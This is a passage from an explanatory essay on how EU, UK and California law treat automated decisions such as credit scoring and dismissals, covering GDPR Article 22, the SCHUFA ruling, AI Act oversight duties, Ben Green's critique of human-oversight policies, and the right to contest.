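The argument depends on the ranking of the payoffs, which Hila assumes rather than measures. If clients can easily recognise good work, or if a firm bears the consequences of its own mistakes, delegating may never be the most profitable choice. The ranking could also be wrong if AI becomes so accurate that checking adds little. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people making decisions with AI often did worse than AI alone, and in such cases two firms that both delegated might be better off than two that both checked. The dilemma is most plausible where mistakes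 are hard to see and somebody else bears the consequences. Lending fits fairly well, because a bank rarely learns that it has refused a reliable tenant, and the tenant bears most of the consequences.

### When a score counts as a decision

Current laws on automated decisions mostly don't penalise delegation. They give people rights against a decision, or they require someone to supervise the machine.

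Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has given explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

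The word "solely" leaves a loophole. In the loan example, an officer looked at the screen and agreed, so the bank could claim that a person had made the decision. European data protection authorities have tried to limit this defence with guidance that requires human involvement to be meaningful rather than token.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to make their payments. Someone who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

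The court ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to the refusal of a consumer loan. Without this ruling, neither company would have had to explain the result, because the lender could not describe how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that it had not made a decision.

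In this ruling, the court recognised that power over a decision can lie in the analysis that comes before the choice, but it did not say how much reliance on that analysis is too much. A bank that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores clearly draws strongly on the scores, but it is harder to tell whether a bank that refuses 60% does.

A later judgment makes the right to contest more useful. In February 2025, the court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract (C-203/22). It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the outcome. The woman in the loan example could learn from such an explanation that the software had considered her loans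 and credit cards but not her rent.

Article 22 of the GDPR may become weaker. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

The UK relaxed its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act generally lets companies make significant decisions automatically, although tighter limits apply if they use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Companies must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. UK law therefore relies less on preventing automated decisions and more on letting people challenge them afterwards.

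California took a narrower approach in September 2026 with a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. Any such rule depends on how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as made by AI alone. Suppose warehouse software lists 40 workers for dismissal and a manager approves the list in ten minutes. That is an average of 15 seconds per worker, which leaves little time to do more than read a name and a score.

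### The duty to supervise

The EU's AI Act tries to make human involvement more than a formality. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many that assess people's creditworthiness or help employers hire and dismiss workers. Developers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

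Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as lending and employment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but they can also use that time to organize their work around systems that nobody has yet been required to make easy to overrule.

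Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, doubts that such duties can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and at correcting it without adding errors of their own.

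Green thinks the policies can therefore do harm. An agency can make a flawed or controversial algorithm seem acceptable by promising that a person will make the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. Elish's "moral crumple zone" describes the same problem from the operator's side.

He proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and give evidence that people can oversee it as the agency promises. The public could then review the justification and evidence before the agency goes ahead.

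Shaw and Nave's experiments support much of Green's argument, since people often followed a chatbot's wrong answers. But people who received payment and feedback rejected more of these answers, so oversight seems to fail in many arrangements but not all. Green's demand for evidence that oversight works is therefore more convincing than a general conclusion that it is useless. Giving an officer a stop button and a training course isn't evidence that the officer will notice a bad refusal.

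### The right to contest

Supporters of a right to contest AI decisions can accept most of Green's criticism. The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued for such a right in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). It differs from a duty to supervise because the person affected by a mistake is the one who looks for it. That person has a strong reason to find it, needs to examine only one case, and may have information that the software lacks.

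Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly because its software ignores rent. An officer who must approve every refusal and has 50 hours to do it can spend three minutes on each, and nothing on his screen shows which 50 are mistakes.

Now suppose the bank lets applicants contest a refusal instead. Of the 50 with a good case, 40 send in proof of their rent, and 60 of the other 950 also complain. In the same 50 hours, the officer can spend half an hour on each of these 100 cases. Mistakes make up 40% of them, and he now has the missing evidence. He can do far more good this way even if he is no better at resisting automation bias.

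A series of successful complaints about rent would also give the bank the feedback it otherwise lacks. The bank could then correct the software for everyone, including the ten applicants who had a good case but never complained.

Those ten are the main weakness of the right to contest. Some people won't know that a machine assessed them, and others won't have the time or confidence to complain. Robodebt's recipients could dispute their debts, but many would have needed payslips from years earlier. A right to contest therefore works best if the organisation has to explain its decision, do most of the work of finding the records, and suspend the consequences until it has reviewed the case. Some harm also happens too quickly for a later challenge to undo it, such as when a self-driving car hits someone, whereas a refused loan applicant can still get her loan next month.

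Contesting a decision made by software does not give people back the power to make such decisions. A bank can reverse 40 of its software's refusals and still use the software for the next 1,000 applicants. Even to reverse those refusals, the bank needs an officer who can judge an application without the software's help. If it no longer employs one, the reviewer may run the application through the software again.
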